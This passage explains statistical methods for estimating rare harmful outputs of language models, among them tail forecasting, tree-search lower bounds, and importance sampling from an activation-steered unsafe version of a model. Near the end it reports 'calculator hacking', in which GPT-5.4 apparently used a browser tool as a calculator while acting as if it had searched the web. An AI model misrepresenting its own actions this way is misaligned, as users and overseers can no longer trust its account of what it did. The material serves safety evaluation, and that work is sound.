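A prompt that has never produced a behaviour may still have come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast risk over far more queries than they test. For each query $x$, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is their name for the per-prompt rate $p(x)$. They then define $Q(n)$ as the probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

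$$P_x[\,p(x) \ge Q(n)\,] = 1/n.$$

With 1,000 test queries, a tester can estimate $Q(100)$ directly, but $Q(100{,}000)$ requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x)),$$

which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises whenever $p(x)$ does. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. They assume that for high scores, its logarithm follows a straight line:

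$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Here $a$ is negative, and $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the larger number of queries. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, $Q(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the tail is nearly straight. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should be of the Gumbel type, by analogy with how language models improve during training. Since an analogy isn't a proof, the main evidence for the line is how accurately it predicts.

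The following numbers for dangerous doses from the medicines model are invented. For simplicity, the line passes through two points instead of being fitted to ten.

| One query in | Has a rate of at least | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −2.63 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −1.00 | Forecast |

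Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score. Jones and colleagues use a line like this to forecast three quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries | 1.7% for 100,000 queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold | One query in 51,000 is above 1% |
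| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one occurrence when each of $n$ queries gets one answer, $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$ | About 12% for 100,000 queries |

On this line, the average rate over all queries is about 1.3 in a million, or 1,300 dangerous answers in a billion uses. The riskiest thousandth of queries would account for about nine-tenths of those answers. A tester who drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of seeing the behaviour.

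### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries meant to obtain the answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old.

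They compared the tail fit with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the upper end of that curve. Ordinary queries therefore dominate the log-normal forecast, although the extreme ones carry most of the risk. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal method |
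|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten, depending on the size of the set being forecast.

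The direction of an error also matters, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The worst-query forecast was too low 34% of the time with the tail fit and 72% of the time with the log-normal method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword within it, because a developer can calculate that quickly from token probabilities. But a model can word the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues identify this reliance on a hand-written target as a weakness of the method.

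Jones and colleagues partly addressed it with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 answers to each query, or 500 where the behaviour was rarer, and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. For sets of up to 10,000 queries, the worst-query forecast had an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest rate in the test would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. This task was easier because the highest rates were large enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

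### When the line misses the worst cases

The forecast depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as later use. Suppose one medicines question in 100,000 concerns a drug that the model confuses with another, and half the answers to these questions recommend a dangerous dose. A test with 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including such a question. If it includes none, the line may describe the other questions very accurately but will miss 5,000 dangerous answers in a billion.

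Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can also fail on real prompts. They took user prompts labelled "toxic" from WildChat and scored each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

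The forecast will also be too low if the tail curves so that high scores become more common than the line implies, even when the test prompts are representative. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. That may be useful to a developer, but it doesn't help someone who has to describe a model as it is.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only on query sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. They expect that the method could extend that far, but their experiments can't confirm it.

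### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues avoid extrapolation by seeking only a lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers to a single prompt. They get this bound by adding up the probabilities of any harmful answers they find, as described in an earlier section.

Their method treats the possible answers as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. The search works as follows:

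1. Choose the most promising unfinished opening, starting with the empty one.
2. Compute the probabilities of the next token, and extend the opening with each of the most likely tokens, 10 or 20 in the experiments.
3. Check each new opening with a harm classifier, which can be a word list, a model or a person.
4. If an opening is harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it. Otherwise, keep it as a candidate for step 1.

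When half the computing budget is gone, the software stops branching and extends the best remaining openings with their most likely tokens.

Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to decide which openings are promising. They average the activations over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. An opening ranks higher if its activations point in that direction and if it is more probable.

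Nothing guarantees that this direction leads to harmful answers, but the bound doesn't depend on it. Let $B$ be the set of harmful openings that the search has found. The search stops at each one, so no opening in $B$ is the beginning of another, and no answer can start with two of them. The sum of their probabilities is therefore the probability that an answer starts with one of them. Every such answer counts as harmful, so

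$$\sum_{b \in B} \pi(b \mid x) \le p(x).$$

Branches the search never visited can only raise the true rate above the bound, so searching in a poor direction wastes time and leaves the bound low but can't make it false.

For example, suppose the search finds an opening that already recommends a dangerous dose, and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, whose product is one in a million. A second opening shares the first token and continues with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, which gives 0.5 in a million. The rate for this prompt is therefore at least 1.5 in a million, even if no sample has shown the behaviour.

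The proof assumes that the classifier is right about each opening and that a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows. The second assumption suits dangerous instructions better than a false statement that the model might correct in its next sentence. Most of the experiments used a word list as the classifier, so strictly speaking they bound the probability that certain words appear.

### Where sampling found nothing

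Nazeri and colleagues compared the search with plain sampling, giving each a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows four of their tests at temperature 1.0 and a top_k of 20. The sampling intervals are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Model and prompt | Rate in the samples | Interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 28% | $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ |
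| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt | 0 | 0 to 6.8% | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another prompt | 10% | 2.7% to 23.5% | $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$ |

In the first three rows, sampling gave a lower limit of zero, partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few answers. The upper limits in the tests where sampling found nothing imply that there were between about 11 and 95 answers. But a larger sample would not easily have matched the search's result. For Llama 3.2 3B, if the true rate were no higher than the minimum proved by the search, a tester would need more than 2 million answers to expect one harmful example. If users sent that prompt a billion times, the model would give at least 400 harmful answers on average.

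The last row shows why the bound isn't an estimate. Sampling puts the rate at 2.7% or more, while the search proved only that it is above $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$. Both are true, but using the second as an estimate would understate the rate by a factor of at least 47 trillion.

Many of the other bounds are too small to matter. The smallest positive one was about $8 \times 10^{-40}$. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so we already know that every possible text has some chance of appearing, unless the decoding setting discards unlikely tokens. Over a billion uses, a bound matters only if it is around one in a billion or higher.

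A small lower bound also can't show that a model is safe. The same search could be used to find harmless answers, and subtracting their total probability from one would give an upper limit on the rate. That would work for one-word answers, but with long free text, the answers found would make up almost none of the total probability.

### Estimating the rate with an altered model

Someone who has the model's weights can estimate a rare rate instead of only bounding it. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, draw answers from that version, and correct for the change. If $q$ is the unsafe version's distribution and $h(y)=1$ marks a harmful answer, the estimate from $k$ answers is

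$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would usually have included no harmful ones. This technique, called importance sampling, can give an estimate that is far too low if the original model gives kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

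The results were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, so the check provides little evidence about much lower rates. A rate for one wording also may not apply to another. In the same study, the model Grok-3 reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest rewording. A proven bound or an accurate estimate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what users will see when they ask the same thing in their own words.

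Earlier work by Wu and Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), took the randomness from the prompts instead. It estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. In small models, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often returned zero at these rates because its search found no input that produced the behaviour, while an extrapolation method tended to give estimates that were too high. Their method did better in most tests that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the extrapolation method could do better when missing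 a danger was treated as much worse than a false alarm. An estimate of zero is especially misleading here because it repeats plain sampling's "never observed" result but looks more authoritative.

### What someone with only samples can claim

Many users can only send prompts and read answers, with no access to weights or token probabilities. They can always report an upper limit on the behaviour's rate from a clean sample. If they draw many answers to each prompt, they can also use Jones and colleagues' forecast, provided the behaviour is frequent enough on some prompts for its rate to be measured. If all 100 answers to every prompt are clean, there are no scores to fit a line to.

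*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers another option for behaviours that come in degrees. It estimates how often a model writes an extremely long response, using prompts that software assembles from random numbers. The method keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest responses, varies them to find more prompts whose responses are at least as long, and repeats.

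For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of responses reached 878 tokens. A tenth of those reached 1,719, and a tenth of those reached 8,118. Of the responses at that level, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000, so the estimated probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335.$$

This took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling would have found about one such response in that many. The method depends on intermediate steps, so a tester could use it for dangerous doses only with a score for how close each answer came to one, rather than a yes-or-no label.

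Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the prompts are artificial. Changing the model that supplies the vocabulary for the prompts altered some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They claim accuracy only within the range they checked against plain sampling, and they report no such check for Claude.

| Method | Access it needs | What it relies on | What it can support |
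|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Answers | Samples from the source that the claim describes | An upper limit of about $3/n$ after $n$ clean samples |
| Tail forecast | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Prompts that resemble later use, and a straight tail | A forecast for a larger number of prompts |
| Tree search | Token probabilities and internal activations | Correct labels, and harm that later text can't undo | A proven lower bound for one prompt |
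| Importance sampling with an altered model | Weights | An unsafe version that covers the original's harmful answers | An estimate for one prompt |
| Stepwise search | Answers, with a graded score | A stated artificial distribution of prompts | An estimate for that distribution |

The tree search uses activations only to choose which branches to explore, so a user who can see only token probabilities could run a cruder version and still get a valid bound. A user who can't see token probabilities can't run either version.

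Outsiders who want to make claims about real use also need realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested whether public conversations could replace a company's private ones. Predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions are still useful for behaviours common enough to appear in the sample.

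Even with realistic prompts, a predicted rate can be wrong. The paper's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected.
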